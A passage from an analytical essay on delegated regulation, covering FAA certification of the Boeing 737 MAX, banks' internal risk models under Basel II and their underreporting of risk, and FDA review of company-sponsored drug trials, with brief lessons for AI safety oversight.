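The rules for derivative aircraft narrowed the review further. Boeing applied to amend the 737's existing type certificate, which dated from 1967, so the FAA concentrated on parts that had changed or that the changes affected. Boeing listed 12 significant changes and included MCAS under the eleventh, "system revisions". Experts consistently told the Special Committee that applying for a new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. That is plausible for MCAS, which was subject to review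 anyway because it was new, but less convincing for the cockpit as a whole. The Lion Air crew faced many confusing warnings at once, and the Special Committee itself wanted the FAA to assess how accumulated changes affect pilots.

The FAA's slow response to the first crash had the least to do with delegation. The agency had the authority to ground the MAX at any time but did not do so until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

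### What the investigators could see

The investigations reached different conclusions partly because they had different tasks and different access to evidence.

| Investigation | Task and access | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | Experts from US and foreign aviation authorities reviewed certification of the flight-control system | Boeing's submissions did not treat MCAS as one complete function; there were signs of undue pressure on the ODA unit |
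| DOT Special Committee, January 2020 | Five experts held interviews and briefings, with a mandate to improve the process and not to find fault | Delegation is appropriate and effective |
| House committee, September 2020 | Democratic staff investigated for 18 months, with about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews | Boeing concealed crucial information, and FAA oversight was grossly insufficient |
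| Senate Commerce Committee, December 2020 | Staff pursued whistleblowers' disclosures for 20 months | Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests during recertification |
| DOT OIG, February 2021 | Auditors examined the FAA's certification process and its oversight of Boeing's ODA | Boeing and the FAA followed the process, but ODA staff were not independent enough |

The Special Committee gave the strongest defence of delegation. It argued that the FAA's own staff could not keep up with new designs alone, and that engineers who leave industry for the agency gradually lose touch with the latest technology. Downer makes a similar argument about tacit knowledge. The committee rejected the label "self-certification" because designees act under FAA supervision and are legally distinct from their employer. It noted that Canadian and European regulators also delegate, and warned that dismantling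 the system could make flying less safe.

These are reasonable points about delegation in general, but the Special Committee was badly placed to judge what had happened on the MAX. It described its approach as collaborative, not investigatory, and it relied mainly on what the FAA, Boeing and other interested groups told it. In January 2020 it found that both Boeing and the FAA had made good-faith efforts to comply. Five months later, the inspector general's timeline (DOT OIG, 2020) showed that Boeing had not submitted documents on the expansion of MCAS.

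The House committee had far better evidence about Boeing's conduct. Democratic staff wrote its report, which often reads more like a prosecution than an audit. House Republicans Sam Graves and Garret Graves drew a milder lesson from the inspector general's timeline. In a statement carried by AJOT, they said that the FAA had followed its process and that the problem lay in assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. But party politics cannot explain all the criticism, since a Republican chaired the Senate investigation. The Senate committee also reported that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

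The most useful evidence on delegation comes from the inspector general, whose auditors examined both the FAA's process and Boeing's and had no obvious stake in defending either. They agreed with the Special Committee that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But they concluded that the ODA's structure did not ensure its staff's independence, and they doubted that the FAA could reliably identify future high-risk problems at the unit. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that they recommended that the agency base its oversight on risk. The FAA had begun developing this approach but had not yet put it into practice.

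### A compliant aircraft

Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification complied with FAA regulations. The House committee responds that two crashes of a compliant aircraft are clear evidence that the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed.

The 737 MAX's compliance has to be judged separately for the certification procedure, the design and the aircraft delivered. The inspector general and the Special Committee both reported that Boeing and the FAA followed the procedure. The FAA also found that the design met its regulations, but it did so without full information about MCAS. The case for compliance is weakest for the delivered aircraft. The certified design included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it knew about the fault.

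If the defence is correct, an aircraft could meet the FAA's requirements even though one faulty sensor could trigger a system that its pilots had never heard of. That is more a criticism of the requirements than a defence of Boeing. Tighter supervision of Boeing's unit would not have fixed the problem, because the supervisors would have been checking against the same requirements. The House committee's argument therefore supports changing the rules at least as strongly as it supports taking work back from Boeing.

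AI safety frameworks have a more severe version of the same weakness. A developer can follow every step of its own framework and still release a dangerous model if the framework's assumptions are wrong. An "FAA for AI" would not help much if it only checked that developers complied with their own frameworks.

### Repairs after 2020

The FAA took a larger role in recertifying the MAX, which it finished in November 2020. According to HSToday, the agency made the compliance findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing's unit. It also used a technical advisory board to check the project team's work. According to Union College, the tasks of such boards include identifying new features whose failure could be catastrophic and determining whether FAA specialists have reviewed all the major issues.

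Even so, the Senate investigators' finding about simulator tests concerns this same recertification. The tests measured how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure, and the original certification had relied on a wrong assumption about that response time. If the investigators are right, Boeing could influence part of the evidence even though the FAA was making the findings itself. An agency that takes certification decisions back from a firm also needs to control the tests it relies on.

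In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the failures. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. It barred the FAA from delegating certain findings until the agency had checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. It also gave the agency a role in approving individual ODA unit members and allowed larger penalties for unduly pressuring them.

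The existing penalties were small. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases, both of which included allegations that it had unduly pressured or interfered with unit members. Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of about that much per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA collected another $5.4 million the same month because Boeing had missed its obligations under a 2015 settlement.

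The rules for derivative aircraft have been slower to change. In 2021 the FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office lists two as still open. Both are directly relevant to how MCAS got through certification. One is to update the rule for changed products so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. The other concerns the FAA group that evaluates pilot training during certification.

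The 2020 law also created an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its ODA. The panel began work in March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Some ODA unit members questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

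Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its unit, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Reorganisation can't remove this risk as long as the people judging compliance work for the applicant, because the applicant controls their pay and careers. A rule against interference then has to be enforced in cases where the pressure may never be explicit.

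The panel addressed 44 of its recommendations to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted all 53, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). By accepting them, the FAA only promised to act, and the panel had found that Boeing's written safety procedures followed international and FAA frameworks while many employees were confused about how to apply them.

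### The door plug and the return of authority

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines only two months earlier (DOT OIG, 2024). The inspector general later judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective.

This was a failure of manufacturing, not of design certification. The FAA was issuing every airworthiness certificate for the MAX at the time, so a government inspector had made the last formal check on the aircraft. Replacing the company's inspector with the government's does little good if the defect is hidden before the inspection, which is a reason to watch the work earlier on the production line.

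The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX to 38 a month. It later relaxed the limit as it gained confidence in Boeing's factories, and the figure reached 47 in the summer of 2026 (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

Over the same period, the agency ran something close to an experiment in delegation. Starting in September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 in alternating weeks. FAA officials expected this to free inspectors to watch critical assembly stages, look for trends and check whether employees could report problems without fear. According to FAA (2026), production quality findings over eight months were comparable whichever side issued the certificates. The agency returned full authority over certificates for both models to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

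Alternating weeks is a sensible design because the aircraft came from the same factories at about the same time, so differences between them should mostly average out. If Boeing's staff had been lenient, they would probably have recorded fewer problems in their weeks than the FAA did in its own. The results were comparable, which is evidence that Boeing's staff were not lenient, at least during the trial.

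The evidence is limited even for final production checks. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results and that Boeing's own authority depended on them, so its staff had a strong reason to be careful. Similar findings could also mean that both sides missed the same hidden defects. The FAA's announcement left out the number and severity of the findings, so outsiders cannot easily judge how large a difference the trial could have detected.

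The trial did not cover design certification. An inspector who issues an airworthiness certificate checks that a finished aircraft matches its approved design, whereas the engineers who approved MCAS had to judge whether the design itself was safe, including whether pilots would react in time. A MAX built exactly to its 2017 design could have passed a perfect final inspection with the dangerous version of MCAS on board. The FAA could test delegated design work in a similar way by having its own engineers assess a random sample of Boeing's findings without knowing what Boeing's unit had concluded.

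### How much the safety record proves

The Special Committee reports that deaths on US air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, and private designees worked on aircraft certification throughout that period. This is good evidence against the claim that delegation inevitably makes aircraft unsafe.

The improvement in safety since 1996 is much weaker evidence that delegation made flying safer. The Special Committee credits better technology, training, procedures and oversight, and no comparison separates the effect of delegation from the effects of these. The choice of starting year also makes the improvement look larger, because 1996 included two major US airline disasters, the ValuJet crash in Florida and the loss of TWA flight 800.

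The 2019 rate of 0.6 deaths per 100 million passengers excludes both 737 MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines, although they happened within that financial year, which began in October 2018. With about a billion US passengers a year, that rate amounts to roughly six deaths, while the two crashes killed 346 people. The rate measures how safely US airlines fly, so it is a poor test of how well the FAA certifies aircraft that Boeing sells around the world.

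Accident investigations have the opposite bias, since they begin with a disaster. Investigators can establish how a particular failure happened, and there is strong evidence that a Boeing representative's concerns stayed inside the company. But investigators cannot tell from one aircraft how often delegated findings are wrong, or whether FAA engineers would make fewer mistakes. Hindsight also makes the warning signs about MCAS look more obvious than they would have been among 93 certification plans and thousands of other decisions.

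The present system also has a much shorter record than the history of delegation suggests. Most of the airliners counted in the safety statistics received their certificates before Boeing's ODA existed, including the 737-800, on which Boeing based the MAX. As of January 2020, the Special Committee named only three Boeing programmes that had used the ODA: the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X. The 777X had not yet entered service, so only two new Boeing airliners certified under the system had done so, and the FAA had grounded each of them at some point.

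## Bank data: internal risk models under Basel II

Bank data are much better than accident investigations for measuring how often delegated judgements are wrong. Under Basel II, a bank with approved models estimates how likely each corporate borrower is to default, and a year later its supervisor can count how many defaulted. Companies often borrow from several banks, so researchers can also compare the banks' estimates for the same borrower.

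These comparisons show that banks tended to report lower risk when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold. It is less clear how much of this was deliberate.

### Why regulators turned to banks' own models

Under Basel I, the 1988 agreement that Basel II replaced, regulators sorted bank assets into a few groups with risk weights between 0% and 100%. Ordinary corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a stable utility as for one to a struggling airline, which would pay more interest. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), critics soon objected that a bank could earn more by choosing the riskier assets in each group, with no increase in its required capital.

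Basel I also required no capital for unused credit lines shorter than a year, so many banks offered 364-day lines. Both practices are regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm lowers the cost of complying with a rule without lowering the risk the rule addresses.

Finer risk weights would leave less room for arbitrage, but someone has to grade each borrower. Banks already did this, using company accounts and their loan officers' knowledge of the business. Basel II therefore let a bank either stay on a standard approach, with a fixed weight of 100% for companies that had no rating from a credit-rating agency, or apply to use its own estimates under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach.

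Regulators wanted banks to invest in better risk management, so they set the IRB formula to require slightly less capital on average. But the models were expensive to build, and only the largest banks adopted them. Behn and colleagues studied 1,603 German banks, and the 45 that applied for an IRB licence accounted for about half of the loans.

### How the formula works

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) divides a bank's loan losses into two parts. Expected losses are the average a bank can forecast, and should cover with the interest it charges and the money it sets aside. Capital is there to absorb unexpected losses, which are the excess over that average in a bad year.

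The formula takes four facts about a loan:

- the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year
- the loss given default (LGD), the share of the debt that the bank would then fail to recover
- the exposure at default (EAD), the amount the borrower would owe at that point
- the maturity, or remaining length of the loan.

The capital required for each euro of exposure, K, is then:

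K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ] × m

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and m is an adjustment for maturity. The expression N(…) converts the average PD into the PD for a year so bad that losses should be worse only once in 1,000 years. Subtracting the average PD removes the expected loss. The risk weight is K divided by 8%, or 12.5 times K.

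The Basel Committee set the formula, the 99.9% confidence level and the values of R, and the bank supplies the PD. In the foundation version of the IRB approach, regulators supply the LGD and EAD, while in the advanced version the bank estimates those as well.

In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it. It then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults. Loan officers could override a probability of default that seemed unreasonable, but frequent overrides could lead the supervisor to demand a new model. These were serious controls, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them.

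### What a lower estimate is worth

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a large company for two and a half years, with a loss given default (LGD) of 45%. The bank first estimates the company's probability of default (PD) at 1% and then lowers it to 0.5%. The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* gives the risk weight for each estimate.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| PD in a very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
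| Risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €92.32 million | €69.61 million |
| Capital at 8% | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

Halving the probability of default (PD) cuts the bank's capital requirement by about €1.82 million, or a quarter. The bank can lend against that capital elsewhere or return it to shareholders.

The saving is proportionally larger for very safe borrowers. Lowering a PD from 0.10% to 0.05% cuts the risk weight by a third, from 29.65% to 19.65%. Lowering it by the same 0.05 percentage points from 1% to 0.95% would barely change the risk weight. A bank that wanted to reduce its required capital through small changes to its PD estimates would therefore start with its safest borrowers.

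Such changes are hard to detect. If a bank has 200 borrowers with a true PD of 1%, it should expect two defaults a year, while an estimate of 0.5% implies one. Two defaults in a year would not prove the lower estimate wrong, because a correct PD of 0.5% would produce two or more in about a quarter of years. Defaults also tend to cluster in recessions, which makes a short record even less informative.

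### German banks and the same borrowers

Behn and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling loans from many banks. They used the German central bank's register to follow loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. The 45 IRB banks switched to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition, each bank estimated PDs for all its loans in the register, but the estimates affected its required capital only in the portfolios that had switched.

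| | Portfolios where the PD affected capital | Portfolios awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Borrowers that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average risk weight under the IRB formula | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks judged borrowers in the switched portfolios to be safer, but those borrowers defaulted more often.

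The averages could mislead if the two sets of portfolios contained different kinds of companies. The main test therefore compares the PDs that two banks gave the same company in the same year, when one bank's portfolio had switched and the other's had not. The PD describes the company, not the terms of a particular loan, so both banks were estimating the same number. PDs were 22% to 29% lower in the portfolios that had switched, where they affected capital. For a company with a typical PD, correcting a gap of this size would raise required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

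This comparison alone cannot show which banks were wrong. Banks awaiting approval overestimated defaults in most years, so their excessive caution may explain part of the gap. Supervisors also delayed approving the weaker models, which might have erred in a different direction. To address this, Behn and colleagues look only at loans that had already switched. If the low estimates were honest errors, they should be largely unrelated to how much a bank gained from them.

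The errors were proportionally largest for the borrowers with the lowest probabilities of default (PDs), where a small change in PD saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted, almost nine times as many. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times the forecast. Banks with less capital also assigned lower PDs to the same company in the same year than better-capitalised banks did. The pattern reversed in the group of loans from the best-capitalised banks.

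This is close to the test Colliard proposed. It is hard to see why honest mistakes would be more common at banks short of capital.

### Did the banks know?

Behn and colleagues' best evidence that banks knew their PDs were too low is that interest rates were higher in the switched portfolios, even for the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its low PD would have had little reason to charge more. This evidence is thinner than the rest. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment schedules and company accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 yearly observations.

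The researchers do not allege fraud, and their results suggest that banks did not simply rewrite their figures, since an existing borrower's PD did not fall significantly when a bank switched it to the new approach. The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. In the switched portfolios, PDs for loans granted in the 12 months after the reform underestimated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than PDs for loans granted in the 12 months before it. Loans still under the standard approach showed no such change.

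One plausible explanation is that loan officers stopped recording bad news that they could leave out. A probability-of-default (PD) model uses a company's accounts and may also use judgements about the quality of its managers or competitive position. An officer who omits a doubt about the managers has not falsified anything, and a supervisor who reviews the model's equations will not find the omission.

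The winner's curse may also explain part of the result, without any bad faith. If several banks make honest random errors in estimating a company's probability of default, and the most optimistic bank wins the loan by offering the best terms, the register will contain too many optimistic estimates. But this would normally lead the winning bank to charge less interest, and the data show the opposite.

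Supervisors had approved all the models for the switched portfolios. Behn and colleagues cannot tell whether the banks had captured the supervisors or the supervisors had missed the problem. The second explanation is plausible, because supervisors were checking hundreds of models one at a time, with far fewer loans in each check than the researchers had, and could not see the interest rates on individual loans.

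### How large was the shortfall?

Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital if they had used actual default rates instead of their reported PDs. That is 76% more than the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans, and a much larger gap than the comparison for a typical company suggests.

The true shortfall was probably smaller. About €24.4 billion of the total comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest reported PDs, and sorting loans this way exaggerates the error in that group. Even if every bank were honest, many of the lowest estimates would be too low by chance. Chance cannot explain everything, since it would also make many of the highest estimates too high, yet borrowers in the highest group defaulted more often than forecast. But it makes the figure for the lowest group, and therefore the total, unreliable as a measure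 of deliberate underreporting.

The conclusions also changed between drafts. The 2014 working paper, *The limits of model-based regulation*, reported that internal estimates underpredicted defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and that loans made under the new approach had higher default and loss rates. A Cato Institute research brief, based on an earlier draft, went further and concluded that banks' total credit risk had increased. In the journal version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) draw narrower, better supported conclusions, focusing on how well banks could absorb losses and on their underreporting of risk. In the 2021 text, they say that the new loans were at least as risky as the others, and they make no claim about whether the reform did more good than harm.

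### Evidence from other banks

Germany might be unusual, but researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere with different methods.

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks that eventually received approval for the IRB approach, across 21 wealthy countries. The ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell once a bank had its approval, and it fell more at weakly capitalised banks. The larger fall at weak banks is stronger evidence of manipulation than the fall itself, because better measurement should not systematically favour the banks that most need capital relief. A fall alone would prove little, since regulators had designed the approach to require somewhat less capital and better measurement could show that some loans were safer than their old weights implied.

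This study covers more countries than the German one but uses less detailed data. A bank's average risk weight can fall because the bank has changed its risk estimates or its lending, and balance-sheet data can only partly separate the two.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower, using American syndicated loans, in which several banks share a single loan. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates than the other members of the same syndicate. The largest difference across a bank's portfolio was 1 percentage point in the probability of default, enough to improve the bank's main capital ratio by up to a third. The same bank also gave lower estimates when it had less capital, so a permanently optimistic modelling style cannot explain the link. Low-capital banks' estimates also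 explained less of the interest rate on a loan, which suggests that those banks priced loans using information that their reported estimates left out.

Risk models for trading can be tested more often than those for lending. A bank reports its value-at-risk, usually the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and supervisors count the days on which it loses more. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied large banks in North America and Europe between 2002 and 2012. They found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate reports.

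Volatile markets could produce the same pattern by eroding a bank's capital and then causing losses larger than its model predicted. To address this, Begley and colleagues used the penalty schedule. A bank pays no extra capital charge for its first four breaches in a year, and the charge then rises in steps, so what the bank gains by underreporting depends on how many breaches it already has. Underreporting changed with this incentive, which unexpected volatility across the markets would not explain.

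### The case for the banks

Banks can reasonably dispute part of this evidence. Under Basel II, they estimate an average probability of default (PD) for normal business conditions, and the capital formula then adjusts it for a bad year. Actual defaults should therefore exceed the estimates during a recession, even at an honest and careful bank, and the German data begin in 2008, when a recession was under way.

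The timing accounts for some of the gap. In 2008 banks predicted that 1.53% of borrowers in the switched portfolios would default, and 3.05% did. By 2010 the figures were 1.99% and 2.30%. But the gap widened again to about 0.8 percentage points in 2011, during the recovery. The same banks' estimates for portfolios awaiting approval were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards. A recession cannot easily explain why the estimates were too low only in the portfolios where low estimates reduced required capital.

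Banks also point out that risk weights can fall for legitimate reasons. A bank may improve its data, record collateral that it had overlooked or move away from risky borrowers. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared risk weights at major international banks. It attributed up to three-quarters of the variation to real differences in the risk of their assets, which risk weights are meant to reflect, and the rest to differences in the practices of banks and supervisors. If an average bank had a capital ratio of 10%, these practices could move an outlier's ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, which is enough to make a weak bank look sound.

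However, comparing banks with each other cannot reveal an error they all share. If every bank halved its estimated probabilities of default, the variation between banks would look much the same.

The IRB approach also had benefits. Its models ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately than the unapproved models did, even though their estimates were too low overall. IRB banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to other German banks, with larger increases for low-PD companies, as regulators had intended. Some of those companies presumably made good use of the money.

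But lending shifted towards the group whose risk banks understated most, and the country's largest banks made a greater share of the loans. The average IRB bank had assets of €133 billion in 2006, compared with €1.3 billion for the others. The rule subsidises size, because only large banks can afford to use it and it then lowers their capital. The higher interest on risky loans did not make up for the missing capital either, because IRB banks paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders over the period, while the other banks as a group retained all of theirs.

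### JPMorgan changes its model

Statistical studies can show a pattern across banks, but they rarely show what made a particular risk estimate fall. JPMorgan's 2012 losses are a useful case because both a US Senate subcommittee and the bank investigated them.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built a very large position in credit derivatives. In January 2012, the position pushed both the office and the bank as a whole over their value-at-risk limits. Managers approved a temporary increase. At the end of the month, the bank introduced a new model that cut the office's reported value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The traders then added to the position, and the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

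The new model contained plain mistakes. It ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one calculation divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market volatility. JPMorgan returned to the old model in May.

The error was probably unintentional, but the office wanted a lower risk number and had pressed for quick approval of the model that produced one. A mistake that doubled the reported risk would surely have received more attention. When a bank checks unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, random errors can turn into systematic underreporting, even if nobody decides to deceive the regulator.

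JPMorgan had told its main bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, about the breach and the coming halving of measured risk. The agency treated the change as a technical matter and did not challenge it at the time. Senate investigators later learned what had happened because they could obtain internal emails after a public loss.

### How much of the 2008 crisis can Basel II explain?

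The IRB approach came too late to cause most of the lending that failed in the crisis. German banks began using it in 2007, when American house prices were already falling. US regulators adopted their version in December 2007 but did not let banks use it to set their actual capital requirements until 2014, so American commercial banks entered the crisis under Basel I.

Gaps in Basel I did contribute to banks' losses. Banks had moved mortgage securities into separate vehicles and promised to lend to those vehicles if investors withdrew. Many of these promises were short-term credit lines, for which Basel I required little or no capital. When investors withdrew in 2007, the banks bore the losses.

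Internal models played a larger part in trading. Regulators had let banks use value-at-risk models to calculate capital for trading positions since the late 1990s, and from 2004 the largest US investment banks could use similar models under a Securities and Exchange Commission programme. These models relied on recent market data, so in the calm years before 2007 they produced low loss estimates for positions that later lost a great deal. The crisis is therefore fair evidence against letting banks model rare trading losses, but weak evidence against the IRB approach.

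The IRB approach left some European banks with less capital during and after the crisis, and it may also have deepened the downturn in lending. Average estimated probabilities of default rose sharply after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, which raised IRB banks' capital requirements. Behn and colleagues report that these banks then cut lending more than others did. Risk-sensitive capital requirements have this drawback even when banks estimate risk honestly.

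### Limiting what models can save

The Basel Committee agreed its main fixes in December 2017, as the last part of Basel III. The changes let banks keep using their own models but reduced how much those models could lower a bank's capital requirements.

Some of the changes limit the inputs. The minimum PD for a corporate borrower rose from 0.03% to 0.05%, which raises the lowest possible risk weight in the example above from 14.44% to 19.65%. The Committee also set minimum values for LGD and stopped banks from using their own LGD estimates for large companies and other banks. Defaults by such borrowers are rare, so neither a bank nor its supervisor has enough data to test those estimates.

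The output floor limits this saving by requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the €100 million loan were a bank's only asset and had a standard weight of 100%, the floor would be €72.5 million. Lowering the PD from 1% to 0.5% would then save €1.59 million of capital instead of €1.82 million, and lowering it further would save nothing.

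The floor applies to the whole bank, so it does not correct individual estimates. A bank whose total is well above the floor can still gain by understating a borrower's probability of default.

Supervisors have also tried to improve their checks on the models. In an annual benchmarking exercise run by the European Banking Authority, banks apply their models to the same portfolios, and supervisors question the outliers. The other banks serve as the second informed party that the theory of delegation recommends, but the comparison will not identify a bank that underestimates risk if its peers underestimate it too.

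Direct inspection seems to have achieved more. In 2017 the European Central Bank began reviewing internal models that supervisors had already approved, with about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. In 2021 it reported that the review had added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of about 12% for the models it examined. Some of this was a safety margin for gaps in the data, so the increase doesn't measure deliberate underreporting.

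Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or models written by supervisors, would solve the problem. They argue that once a measure determines a bank's costs, the bank will change its behaviour in ways that make the measure less accurate. This is a good reason to expect some gaming under any rule, but a weaker one for letting banks keep designing the models. Behn and colleagues also accept that supervisors' models would probably have a smaller downward bias.

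### The rules in December 2026

The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to the same reforms in 2017 but have since taken different routes.

The EU has applied most of its version since January 2025. Its output floor started at 50% and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The floor is meant to guard against banks' own estimates, but until the end of 2032 it depends partly on them. When calculating the floor, a bank may use a weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company if the bank estimates the company's PD at 0.5% or less. In the worked example, lowering the PD from 1% to 0.5% would bring the loan under this exception and reduce the floor from €72.5 million to about €47.1 million, so the floor would no longer bind.

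The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version to 1 January 2027, with the floor also due to reach 72.5% in 2030.

US regulators went further in March 2026, when they proposed ending the use of internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures, according to the summary in RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). The new approach would apply to "Category I and II" firms, the largest and most international American banks, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). Fixed weights would replace these banks' own estimates of the probability of default on their loans.

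The proposal also drops the output floor, which a 2023 version would have set at 72.5% (Simpson Thacher, a law firm, 2026). *US blows the floors off Basel III*, in the trade publication Risk.net, points out that American regulators had fought hard to include the floor in the international agreement. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's former head of supervision, criticised the "downward deviations" from that agreement. His successor, Michelle Bowman, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards.

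Dropping the floor matters more for trading, where banks could still use internal models, than for lending, where they would have no model-based figure for a floor to limit. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes a move from firm-wide models to models for individual trading desks. That may make bad models easier to find, because gains at one desk would no longer mask a large loss at another. But the evidence from Begley and colleagues concerns this kind of self-reported trading risk, and without the floor there would be no overall limit on how far a bank could lower its capital requirement with its models.

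Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the rules by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, they would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, so probably around the middle of 2027. Large American banks would then have no PDs to understate for capital purposes, but they would regain some of the opportunity they had under Basel I to pick the riskiest borrowers within each fixed category.

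## Trial comparisons: company-run drug studies and the FDA

Drug approval leaves less to the firm than Basel II's internal-models approach does. The sponsor produces the evidence on its own drug, but the FDA, a public agency, decides whether to approve it. This helps explain why scholars such as Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have asked whether AI needs its own FDA.

Bias is easier to measure in drug trials than in aircraft certification. Companies, universities and governments often test the same drug, so researchers can compare results by funder. The FDA also publishes its reviews of drugs it approves, so researchers can compare what a company showed the regulator with what it showed doctors. Company funding distorts the published evidence, mostly because unfavourable trials go unpublished. The FDA detects much of this distortion, but it is worse at catching poor trial designs, false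 data from hospitals and harms that emerge late.

### From first dose to decision

Before giving a new drug to people, a company sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. It contains the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and the protocol, or written plan, for the first human trial. If the agency does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin.

Phase 1 trials test safety and dosage in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works in patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in hundreds or thousands of people. Those that provide the main evidence for approval are called pivotal trials. Sponsors usually discuss the design of these trials with FDA staff, who may object that a trial is too short or measures the wrong outcome. But the sponsor writes the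 protocol, chooses the hospitals and hires the contractors.

The sponsor then applies for approval, submitting its trial results and data on individual patients. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses, often under different assumptions, while physicians study the safety data and inspectors visit some of the hospitals. In difficult cases the agency consults a committee of outside experts, whose vote is not binding. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it will not approve the application as it stands. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, cites an analysis in which 37% of drugs and biologics received such a letter in the 2018–2022 funding cycle.

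A drug company would find it much harder to keep a bad trial result to itself than Boeing did with its simulator test of MCAS, because the FDA usually has the trial's protocol on file and can ask for the results.

### The 1962 standard and who pays for review

Until 1962 a sponsor had to show only that its drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA failed to object in time. Congress changed the law after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The new law required sponsors to get the agency's approval and to provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. Because the law called for "investigations" in the plural, the FDA generally required two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence".

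A second trial mainly protects against a useless drug succeeding by luck. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce a result at least as favourable no more than 2.5% of the time. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) calculate that requiring two successes cuts the chance of a false positive from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000.

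Since 1992 companies have also paid fees for the FDA's review. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. In return, the FDA works to deadlines, usually ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one, after an initial 60-day check.

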